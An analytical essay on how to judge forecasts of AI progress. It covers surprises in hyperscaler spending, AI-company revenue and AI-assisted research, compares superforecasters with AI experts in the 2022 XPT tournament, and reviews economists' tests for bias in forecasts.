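Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that analysts' average forecast, or consensus, implied spending growth of roughly 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025. The actual figures below for those years are from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which lists spending of $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. The 2026 outcome is a range of estimates from that summer.

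| | Consensus at or just before the start of the year | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | growth of about 20% | growth of 56% | +0.27 |
| 2025 | growth of about 20% | growth of 73% | +0.36 |
| 2026 | $527 billion | $755–799 billion | +0.36 to +0.42 |

The lower figure for 2026 is from Goldman Sachs. The higher one adds the $330 billion that five companies spent in the first half of the year to the $469 billion analysts expected for the second half, according to *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026). The sources don't all count the same companies, so the last error is less exact than the others. In 2023, before the boom, spending fell by 3%.

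The misses were larger at longer horizons. In *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, a late-2025 article for the investment firm Coatue, Barton put the consensus forecast for 2026 capital spending at about $518 billion. That was 65% above what analysts had expected at the start of 2025, which implies an earlier forecast of about $314 billion. The outcome will be around two and a half times that earlier forecast, an error of about +0.9. Slightly more than half of the error was apparent by late 2025, and the rest emerged in 2026.

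A single lasting surge could explain the two-year error, but it fits the table less well, because analysts made a new forecast each January after seeing the previous year's surprise. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs warned that the consensus had been too low two years running, and thought spending could exceed the 2026 consensus by as much as $200 billion. That would bring spending to $727 billion, still below the later estimates. In January, its analysts also expected spending growth to slow during 2026, according to Fortune (2026). On Vanguard's figures, growth rose again, to 87%.

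Some of the surprise may reflect analysts' habit of setting their first estimates too low. Barron's found that over the past decade, analysts raised their initial estimates for these companies by an average of 33%, or +0.29 in logarithms. By August 2026, they had already raised their estimates for the 2027 financial year by 183%, or +1.04. An investor who expected the usual revision would still have been surprised by roughly +0.75.

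Unexpected spending also overstates the unexpected growth in computation. The spending totals include buildings, power equipment and projects unrelated to AI, and in 2026 some of the money went on more expensive memory and servers. If equipment cost 20% more than expected, a spending surprise of +0.40 would buy only +0.22 more computation. Forecasts of computation itself have missed by less. For example, Cotra's 2020 forecast of growth in the physical computation used for training was too low by about 0.25 a year.

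Spending surprises of this size explain only a small part of the largest benchmark misses. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low by 3.5 logits, with three months of 2026 still to go. The two-year spending error was +0.9 in natural logarithms, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. Even on the generous assumption that all of it became extra computation for training, each tenfold increase in computation would have to add about 9 logits to account for the miss, enough to raise a benchmark score from 1% to nearly 99%.

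### Revenue

AI companies' revenue is both an input to AI progress, because it pays for computation, and an outcome, because it measures how useful customers find the companies' systems. The forecasts below are for annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year.

| | Forecast ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 16 | 30.4 | +0.64 |
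| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | 90 | 100 by July | at least +0.11 |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company, September 2026 | 38 | about 65 | +0.54 |
| Anthropic's own projection for 2026 | 20–26 | about 65 in September | +0.92 to +1.18 |

The AI Digest error has two parts. The organisers gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, so the out-of-date figure accounts for ln(6.4/4.7), or +0.31, of the error. The other +0.33 arose because the median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, while revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.75. Only this second part is evidence of whether respondents expected AI companies to grow too slowly.

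Respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which would be lower for a growing company. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year's total, while the rest were too vague to classify. It doubts that confusion explains much of the error, because anyone who multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate would reach the same answer under either reading.

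The superforecasters' error will probably grow. If the two companies' revenue grew at an annual rate of only 3x after July, it would reach about $158 billion by the end of December, and the error would be +0.56. The forecast in *AI 2027* needs a different adjustment because it is a mode, which is probably lower than its writers' median.

Anthropic's projection is the most informative of the four because the company knew its own orders, prices and product plans. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported the projected range in October 2025, and Todd's figures show annualised revenue reaching at least two and a half times that range within a year. The projection may have been cautious, since companies have reasons to give investors figures they can beat. Still, if the best-informed forecaster missed by more than the superforecasters and *AI 2027* did, outsiders probably could not have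 foreseen much of the 2026 surge.

Using the earlier data to forecast OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue separately would have reduced the error. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. When one company grows much faster than another, it makes up a growing share of the total, so the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's $0.9 billion. Multiplying the first by 3.5 and the second by 10 gives $28 billion a year later, close to the actual $30.4 billion. Todd's growth rates include later years, so respondents could not have known them exactly.

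Revenue forecasts can also be too high. Todd thinks this may be true of his own median forecast, which was $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026.

### AI's contribution to its own development

The most recent surprise may not have come from spending or hardware prices. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation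 did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for around 80% of it, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

If METR is right about training computation, the boom in capital spending did not drive this acceleration by making training runs grow faster than before. But steady growth in computation can still surprise someone who expected it to slow down.

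The figure of 1.9 varies considerably with the choice of method and models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Infobae also reports METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

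*AI 2027* forecast an acceleration like this one, but Mowshowitz says it came several months ahead of that timeline. He also says that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate for a year, Greenblatt's forecast would be too low by 0.6 to 0.75 years' worth of progress at the old rate. At the 1.4 times found for all developers together, it would be too low by only 0.1 to 0.25 years' worth.

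In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research.

An earlier survey, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029, defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In this pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. A threefold acceleration is a higher threshold than METR's doubling, and the deadline is more than two years away, so neither forecast has failed. Both groups also thought that growth in physical computation was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after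 a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up. METR's finding about training computation fits their expectation about physical computation.

The acceleration came too late to explain most of the misses in forecasts for 2025. If the pace of progress nearly doubled at the start of October 2025, that would have added less than three months of extra progress by the end of December. The acceleration has also been partly hidden from the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz argues that without such internal models, the data could also fit a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Forecasts scored on public results may not show the full effect until 2027.

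### How many separate surprises there were

Chip performance per dollar stayed close to its old trend between 2023 and 2025, with a surprise of between zero and +0.3 over the whole period. Rents then moved against developers by at least 0.3. Capital spending exceeded the consensus forecast by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for three years, and most revenue forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were too low by 0.5 or more. If METR's central estimate is right, the pace of research at Anthropic exceeded Greenblatt's forecast by 0.4 to 0.5.

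The errors in revenue, capital spending and rents are not independent, because unexpectedly strong demand for AI is a common cause of all three. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later, and that the same customers' demand for computation helped push up rents. Hyperscalers also build data centres because they expect revenue, and their orders compete for the same scarce memory. The three annual errors in capital spending belong to one continuing boom, so they don't count as three separate surprises.

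That leaves about two separate surprises, in demand for AI and in how much AI has helped with research since late 2025. Even these may not be fully independent, because better models both attract customers and speed up research. If two independent surprises are each equally likely to go either way, the chance that both favour faster progress is one in four. Counting the three capital spending errors, the four revenue errors and the research acceleration as eight independent surprises would greatly overstate how unlikely it was for them all to do so.

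## Comparing forecasters who faced the same shocks

An evaluator needs records of expected inputs to subtract input surprises from an error, and most surveys never collected them. Comparing two forecasters who answered the same question on the same date doesn't require those records. Any later funding surge or memory shortage affected both errors equally, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one error from the other.

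### What cancels and what doesn't

In the error model used earlier, the difference between the errors of forecasters A and B in target period t is

e(A,t) − e(B,t) = [b(A) − b(B)] + [u(A,t) − u(B,t)]

The common shock c(t) cancels, but so does any bias the two forecasters share, as with Cara and Elif earlier. Averaging over many questions shrinks the noise, u, and leaves the relative bias, b(A) − b(B).

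The outcome cancels as well. Since each error is the outcome minus the forecast,

e(A) − e(B) = f(B) − f(A)

An evaluator can therefore estimate relative bias as soon as people have made their forecasts. For example, participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament that asked about AI inputs, also forecast when a single AI system would pass four demanding tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median forecast of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. This 14-year gap will be the same whenever such a system arrives.

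Accuracy does depend on the outcome, so shocks don't cancel when we compare forecasters' accuracy. Suppose the evidence supports forecasting a score of 50%. B forecasts 50%, and A forecasts 60%, which is too high. An unforeseeable surge in funding then raises the score to 70%. A misses by 10 points and B by 20, although B made the better forecast. The higher forecast is closer whenever the outcome is above the midpoint between the two, which is 55% here. During a long boom, the forecasters who predict the most progress will look the most accurate, even if they were only lucky.

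A gap between forecasts may also reflect a difference in information. If A knows more than B, A's forecasts should be higher than B's mainly on the questions where B turns out to be too low. An evaluator can test this with a regression across questions:

e(B) = a + λ × [f(A) − f(B)] + v

where v is the part the line does not fit. If λ is 0, the gap between the forecasts says nothing about B's errors. If λ is 1, B would have done best to move all the way to A's forecasts, apart from the constant a, which contains any average shock and any remaining bias. Suppose B's errors on four benchmarks are +5, +9, +13 and +17, and A's forecasts are higher than B's by 0, 4, 8 and 12 points. Then λ is 1 and a is 5. A knew which benchmarks would improve fastest, but both forecasters were too low by a further 5 points on every benchmark, and the comparison can't show whether a shock or a shared bias caused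 that.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other fields. They worked through four stages over several months, discussing their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Everyone stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

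By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had assigned to the observed results on four AI questions. Three are about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth is about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

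| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

A forecaster who gave the observed result a low probability may have predicted too low or too high. Suppose a score ends between 70% and 80%, and two people each gave that range a 10% chance. If the first put 85% on lower scores and the second put 85% on higher scores, the first predicted too low and the second too high. The institute says that scores on the three benchmarks were higher than participants had anticipated, so those forecasts were too low. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year of the first gold, so nearly all of the probability they did not give to the actual result was on later years.

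Another weakness of the Olympiad question is that it could be included in the 38 only because the gold came early. A question about the year of an event usually stays open until the event happens. Under Lehmann's rule of scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed, the Olympiad question would not count yet. Without it, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for AI experts, so the gap between the groups remains.

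Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not a significant difference. By comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The large gap on AI is not visible in the overall accuracy scores.

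Forecasts from elsewhere are harder to compare with the tournament's, even when they concern the same benchmarks. *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), a Metaculus question, covered the harder QuALITY questions. The crowd forecast 80.6, and the result was 69.7. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's median for 2023 was 76.3, and the result was 69.6. Both forecasts were too high, whereas the tournament's were too low. But the QuALITY question used harder material and a different scoring method, and the MATH question had an earlier target date. Metaculus users can also revise their forecasts after a question opens, so the crowd may have seen results that came out after October 2022. The difference between the errors therefore reflects differences in the questions and the available news as well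 as relative bias.

### How many comparisons the four questions provide

If the four AI outcomes were independent, they would be strong evidence that the AI experts' distributions were better than the superforecasters'. The ratios in the table multiply to about 65, so the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Without the Olympiad, the product is about 17.

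But the outcomes were far from independent. All four depended on progress in language models, two were about mathematics, and the investment boom that followed ChatGPT probably helped with all of them. If their pairwise correlation was 0.5, the effective number of questions is 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, and the ratio falls to roughly 5. If a single shock decided all four, the ratio is about 3, the same as for one typical question.

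Counting wins overstates the evidence even more. The AI experts did better on all four questions, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each comparison were an independent coin toss. But if the experts had forecast faster progress on every question, one large positive shock would have been enough for them to win all four.

The groups also contain fewer independent opinions than their size suggests. Only nine AI experts answered the question about when advanced AI would arrive, and only five answered a related question about artificial general intelligence. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusually bold experts could account for much of the gap. There were many more superforecasters, but they influenced one another. During the tournament, the standard deviation of their median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%.

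A second set of contests supports the finding about superforecasters. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. Superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind underestimated it the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt stated their uncertainty most accurately.

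By the second year, the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress. That year's shocks affected both groups, so they can't explain why only one group's forecasts improved. The superforecasters may have been slower to learn from the first year's results, or the researchers may have overcorrected and then been lucky. These contests are not fully independent of the XPT, which also covered MATH and the same period of rapid progress in language models.

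### The comparison with climate technology

Comparing the same people's forecasts on different subjects instead removes any tendency they have to expect slow progress everywhere, but leaves the shocks that affected each subject. XPT participants also forecast two climate technologies for 2024, green hydrogen (made with renewable electricity) and direct air capture (which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere). The errors below are log ratios, with the sign reversed for the price of hydrogen so that a negative number means slower progress than forecast.

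| | Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Error | Experts' median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen, dollars per kg | 7.50 | 4.50 | −0.51 | 3.50 | −0.76 |
| Direct air capture, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | −3.5 | 0.60 | −4.1 |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. General pessimism about technology would have lowered these forecasts as well as those for AI, so it is unlikely to explain the AI errors unless setbacks in climate technology were large enough to hide it. Rising interest rates might have been one such setback, because both technologies need expensive equipment. But participants overestimated direct air capture by a factor of at least 32, so if they were pessimistic, setbacks must have reduced its progress by an even larger factor.

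The superforecasters are the only group in which the same people clearly forecast both AI and climate technology, because the climate experts were probably not the AI experts. The superforecasters' forecasts were too low for AI and too high for climate technology, which leaves at least three explanations.

One possibility is that they were too cautious about AI in particular. Their teams' written reasons offer some support for this. According to Hadshar, several teams argued for later dates because AI enthusiasts had a long record of excessive optimism. One team noted that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's bold predictions had not come true, and another cited an argument that even Metaculus was too optimistic about technology. But these arguments concerned human-level AI and its risks, and the participants may have reasoned differently about next year's benchmark scores. The failed predictions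 were also evidence, so considering them was a mistake only if the forecasters gave them too much weight. Other team members pointed out at the time that AI had recently reached milestones earlier than experts expected.

The participants may instead have been not especially cautious about AI, and shocks may simply have helped AI and hindered climate technology. This would not be unusual with so few independent outcomes in each subject.

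Another explanation may be that forecasters expect most technologies to improve at similar, moderate rates. They would then underpredict whatever improves fastest and overpredict whatever improves slowest, even if they treated AI like any other technology. Forecasts of fast-moving technologies outside AI would help test this, such as the XPT's question about the share of electricity from solar and wind in 2030. If forecasters also underpredicted technologies like these, caution specific to AI would be a less convincing explanation.

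The table also casts doubt on whether experts were closer on AI because they had better information. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on climate technology, where this made their forecasts worse. In terms of the regression above, the gap between the two groups does not predict the direction of the superforecasters' errors. This pattern looks more like general optimism than better information, though AI experts could still have had useful information that climate experts lacked.

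Superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most of the tournament's questions, and Hadshar reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI. But much of that disagreement was about long-run risks. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed considerably more about near-term AI outcomes, and that AI experts gave only somewhat earlier dates for capability milestones.

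### Simple rules as a third forecaster

Both groups underpredicted AI progress, and comparing them cannot show whether they shared a bias. A formula that uses only past data can help, because the common shock affects its error too, but concern for reputation and a habit of trimming forecasts do not. Economists have long used such formulas as benchmarks. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, argued that comparing forecasts with perfection is unrealistic, and that a fairer standard accounts for how hard each variable is to forecast.

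The two most common rules are "no change", which repeats the latest value, and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of growth. Suppose the best score on a benchmark has risen from 5% to 10% over the past year, a panel forecasts 25% in two years, and the score actually reaches 50%.

| | Forecast | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | +40 |
| Trend in percentage points | 20% | +30 |
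| Panel | 25% | +25 |
| Trend in logits | 33% | +17 |

The panel's error was 8 points larger than the error from extrapolating the trend in logits. A later shock can't explain the difference, because it would have raised both errors equally. The difference comes from the panel's decision to forecast below the trend. The other 17 points of the panel's error may reflect a shock, or an acceleration that the panel could have foreseen but that extrapolation would miss.

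The 8 points are not necessarily a bias, because the panel may have had a good reason to expect a slowdown, such as a known chip shortage, that turned out to be wrong. There is much better evidence that a panel is too cautious if it forecasts below the trend year after year and the trend is closer nearly every time. But the evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the outcomes. Here the panel beat the trend in percentage points but lost to the trend in logits, so an evaluator who chose afterwards could reach either conclusion.

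In the XPT, individual participants did not beat either rule, "no change" or trend extrapolation, across the 38 questions. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, since individual mistakes partly cancelled. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but none that it beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

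That explanation does not fit the AI questions. The best score recorded on a fixed benchmark doesn't fall, so "no change" is the lowest sensible forecast. When the outcome is higher than people forecast, "no change" misses by at least as much as they do. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the respondents' median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points on the four percentage benchmarks. A forecast of "no change" from the scores that Epoch AI lists for the time the survey opened would have been too low by an average of 40 points.

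It is less clear whether trend extrapolation would have beaten people on the XPT's AI questions, because the institute's overall result combines those questions with ones on other subjects. The tournament's forecasts of AI inputs give some indirect evidence. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with Epoch AI's figures, which extended historical trends. Its "experts" include those from outside AI.

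| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.21–0.65 |
| Growth in spending on the largest training run (a year) | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |

Both groups forecast much slower growth than past trends implied, which comparing them only with each other would not reveal. The later estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 (0.48 orders of magnitude) a year, is within Epoch AI's range and above both of the others. However, the tournament asked only about image recognition, which could explain some of this gap.

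Forecasters sometimes have good reason to depart from a trend. One team in the tournament calculated that, if an earlier trend continued, the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford. No developer spent close to that on a single run. A formula that extended the trend would have forecast far too much spending, so the participants were right to reject the trend, even if they then expected too little growth.

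An evaluator could still run the test for the AI questions by fitting a trend to the benchmark scores published before 31 October 2022 and comparing the extrapolated scores with the participants' median forecasts. Recently created benchmarks had few earlier scores, so the fitted trend would depend heavily on one or two results. Choosing one formula for its accuracy on older benchmarks and using it for every benchmark would at least prevent the evaluator from picking whichever trend makes the participants look biased.

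## Checking whether the error could have been predicted and corrected at the time

Comparing forecasters can show that one is more biased than another, but not whether either could have known how much to add to the next forecast. The strictest test of bias limits the evaluator to information the forecasters had at the time. The evaluator estimates the bias from the errors known on a given date, adds that estimate to the next forecast, and repeats this at each later date. If the corrected forecasts are closer to the outcomes than the originals, the forecasters could have done better with what they already knew.

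### Correcting each forecast from earlier errors

Suppose a panel forecasts a benchmark score one year ahead in each of five years. The entries are in points.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original error | +8 | +4 | +9 | −1 | +5 |
| Average of earlier errors | | +8 | +6 | +7 | +5 |
| Error after adding that average | | −4 | +3 | −8 | 0 |

Over years 2 to 5, the correction reduces the sum of squared errors by 28%, from 123 to 89. Adding the average of all five errors every year would have reduced it by 57%, but nobody knew that average in year 2. Economists call the first calculation out-of-sample and the second in-sample.

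With longer horizons, the correction has to rely on older errors. A panel making a two-year forecast in January 2026 knows only the errors of two-year forecasts it made in January 2024 or earlier.

A correction can also do harm, because it adds the noise in its own estimate. If the true bias is b, each year's shock has a standard deviation of σ, and the evaluator has n independent past errors, the expected squared error is

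σ² + b² without the correction

σ² + σ²/n with it

The correction therefore helps on average only if the bias is larger than σ/√n, which is half a typical shock after four years. If a panel is 5 points too low every year and a typical shock is 10 points, the expected squared error after four years is 125 with or without the full correction. Adding half the average error, as the Bayesian estimate would give for a record of that length, lowers it to 112.5.

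Webb tried the test on inflation forecasts by an American company, Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates. For 1970 to early 1984, the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression gave a constant of 3.23 and a slope of 0.60, and the joint test rejected unbiasedness at the 1% level. Someone using those estimates to correct Wharton's forecasts in hindsight would have raised those below about 8% and lowered those above it.

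Wharton could not have known those estimates at the time, so Webb fitted the regression to the first 25 quarters only and used it to adjust the next forecast. He then refitted it with one more quarter each time until he had 32 adjusted forecasts. Their root mean squared error was 1.565 percentage points, slightly worse than the 1.538 for Wharton's published forecasts. Webb also fitted the regression to revised inflation figures that Wharton didn't yet have, which probably favoured the adjusted forecasts.

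Webb argues that a forecaster can learn about a bias from past errors only if the bias is stable. If the regression's coefficients change, a correction based on past errors does not suit later forecasts. He accepts that the Wharton result may be an accident of a small sample, but adds that the same may be true of many findings of bias.

### Which biases pass the test

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) applied the same idea to four American surveys, two of professionals and two of households. The oldest, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, goes back to 1968. For the professional forecasts, Eva and Winkler used the first 40 quarters to estimate each bias, corrected the next forecast, and re-estimated the bias as each new outcome arrived. To judge whether an improvement could be luck, they simulated 10,000 histories in which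 errors were unpredictable.

The table shows how much their simplest correction, adding the average past error, reduced the average squared error. Negative numbers mean the correction made the forecasts worse.

| | With hindsight | With errors known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 0.6% | −4.0% |
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | −2.5% | −41.6% |
| Three-month Treasury yield | 18.3% | 12.9% |
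| Ten-year Treasury yield | 32.3% | 29.5% |
| Yield on Baa corporate bonds | 43.9% | 40.2% |
| Household inflation expectations, Michigan survey average | 23.9% | 2.8% |
| Household inflation expectations, New York Fed survey average | 25.0% | −10.4% |

The correction improved the forecasts for all eight interest rates studied, but for almost none of the 12 other economic variables. More elaborate corrections, based on the last error or the level of the forecast, also mostly failed for those other variables.

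The household results show that a correction people could have learned from past errors can stop working. For two decades from about 1990, average household expectations in the Michigan survey stayed above actual inflation, so lowering them would have made them consistently more accurate. After 2020, inflation rose faster than expectations, and the same correction would have made them less accurate. The New York survey began only in 2013, so the years after 2020 make up much more of its record than of Michigan's.

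The interest rate result has a similar weakness. Rates fell for most of the period, so the correction worked during one long decline, and slow learning about a long-run trend could have produced the same errors. Someone who only wants a better forecast doesn't need to know what caused the errors, as long as the decline continues. But a correction learned while AI progress is speeding up would make forecasts worse if progress slowed down.

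One other bias passed the test for all 23 variables. Professional forecasters who had been above the group's average last time tended to be too high the next time, and those who had been below it tended to be too low. Moving each person's forecast towards the average reduced squared errors by between 1% and 21%. These errors largely cancel across a panel, so they can't explain why experts as a group would expect too little AI progress. They are, however, a good reason to use the panel's median instead of a single expert's forecast.

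One objection is that the test has low power, meaning it often misses real biases. Eva and Winkler agree that an in-sample test is more powerful when the bias is stable and the evaluator has the right model of it. But they argue that evaluators can rarely be confident of either, and that finding a bias in past forecasts is of limited use if it doesn't help anyone improve the next forecast. They think the corrections failed mainly because the biases changed over time. Using only the most recent ten years of errors did not help, because the shorter record made the estimates noisier.

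This reply is more convincing for economic surveys than for AI. Eva and Winkler required at least 80 periods of data. Most AI surveys cover only a few years, so a failed correction is weak evidence that AI experts are unbiased.

### Forecasts that move too slowly

Forecasts can also err in one direction because people revise them too slowly. If a panel forecasts the same outcome several times, an evaluator can check for this by looking at the revisions. A good forecast includes everything the forecaster knows, so only new information should change it, and one revision should not predict the next. If forecasts for the end of 2027 tend to rise in July after rising in January, the panel probably should have raised them further in January. Evaluators can check this before 2027 ends.

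Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of them. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions by major forecasters from 1978 to 1982. They concluded that forecasters were slow to take in news and seemed to avoid large, sudden changes, which can make them look inconsistent.

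A second test, which the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko made popular in 2015, compares revisions with the errors that follow:

y − f(new) = β × [f(new) − f(old)] + v

where y is the outcome, f(old) and f(new) are the panel's average forecasts before and after the revision, and v is the rest of the error. Suppose the old forecast was 40%, the latest evidence supports 55%, and the panel moves only two-thirds of the way, to 50%. It has revised its forecast by +10 points and is still 5 points too low, so β is 0.5. In general, a panel that moves a fraction g of the way has a β of (1 − g)/g. If β stays the same, anyone can improve the panel's forecasts by adding β times the latest revision.

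For inflation forecasts, β changes over time. Tabor's *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* estimates it at 1.12 for the 1970s but only 0.07 for 1980 to 2019. When Tabor and the economist Roman Frydman estimated the dates of the changes from the data, β was significantly positive only from spring 1972 to early 1974.

Eva and Winkler found that correcting for slow revision made forecasts worse for most economic variables. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, forecasters cut their growth forecasts, the correction cut them further, and the economy then recovered faster than even the original forecasts implied. The correction did improve most interest rate forecasts, by up to 21%, but Eva and Winkler think this mostly reflects the average bias they had already found. When rates fall for decades, both revisions and errors tend to be negative, so they appear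 related. AI forecasts that everyone keeps raising have the same problem. Evaluators should therefore include a constant in the regression, which separates the average error from the effect of revisions.

### Why a group can be slow when its members are not

A panel's average can adjust too slowly even if every member responds to news correctly, because members have private information. Private information also causes the averaging problem in Keane and Runkle's work on inflation forecasts.

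Suppose a benchmark score will end at either 30% or 50%, with even odds, so every panelist forecasts 40%. Each panelist then hears a private rumour that is right three times in four. Those who hear that the score will be high should move to 45%, and the others to 35%.

If the score is going to be 50%, three-quarters of the panel hear the high rumour, and the average rises to 42.5%, which is still 7.5 points too low. If the score is going to be 30%, the average falls to 37.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. In both cases the average moves in the right direction, but not far enough. But a panelist who moved up to 45% will be 5 points too low three times in four and 15 points too high one time in four, so their expected error is zero. They have no reason to go higher without knowing what the others heard.

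Once the organisers publish the average, the panelists do know. If they still stop short in the next survey, they are ignoring public information.

The evidence on individuals is mixed. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, found that individuals under-reacted to news in two surveys of professionals and one of households. Other economists have found that individual professionals often overreact, so when they raise their forecasts, the new forecasts tend to be too high. Sung explains how individuals can overreact while the average forecast adjusts too slowly. People can't perfectly recall what they already know, so they give new information too much weight, but the noise in that information still keeps the average from moving far enough.

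### When a repeated surprise becomes a bias

Experts may have had good reason not to expect the first funding surge. They had less excuse for not expecting the third if they could have learned from the first two that another was likely. Failing to expect another surge is a bias to the extent that experts could have predicted it from information available on the forecast date. Webb adds a useful requirement that the evaluator identify the information the forecasters had but did not use.

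In the earlier example, a funding surge had a one-in-five chance and added 10 points to a benchmark score, so the forecast should have included 2 points for it. Now suppose nobody knows the yearly chance exactly. The forecasters start as if they had seen one surge in five years, and they update their estimate each year. If a surge comes in the first year, their estimate rises to two in six, and if another comes in the second year, it rises to three in seven.

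| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a surge | 20% | 33% | 43% |
| Points to include in the forecast | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Error if a surge comes | +8.0 | +6.7 | +5.7 |

A forecaster who learns correctly still forecasts too low three times in a row, but by less each time. A forecaster who continues to allow only 2 points for a surge in year 3 misses by 8.0 points. Of that miss, 5.7 points are shock. The other 2.3 are bias, because the first two surges had already made a third surge more likely. A forecaster who allows nothing for a surge has a bias of 4.3 points.

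The size of the bias depends on how much the forecasters knew at the start. If they had seen ten surges in 50 years, two more would raise the estimated yearly chance of a surge only from 20% to 23%, and a forecaster who still included 2 points for surges would have a bias of 0.3 points. AI has no such history of funding booms, so a forecast that hardly changed after two booms is hard to defend.

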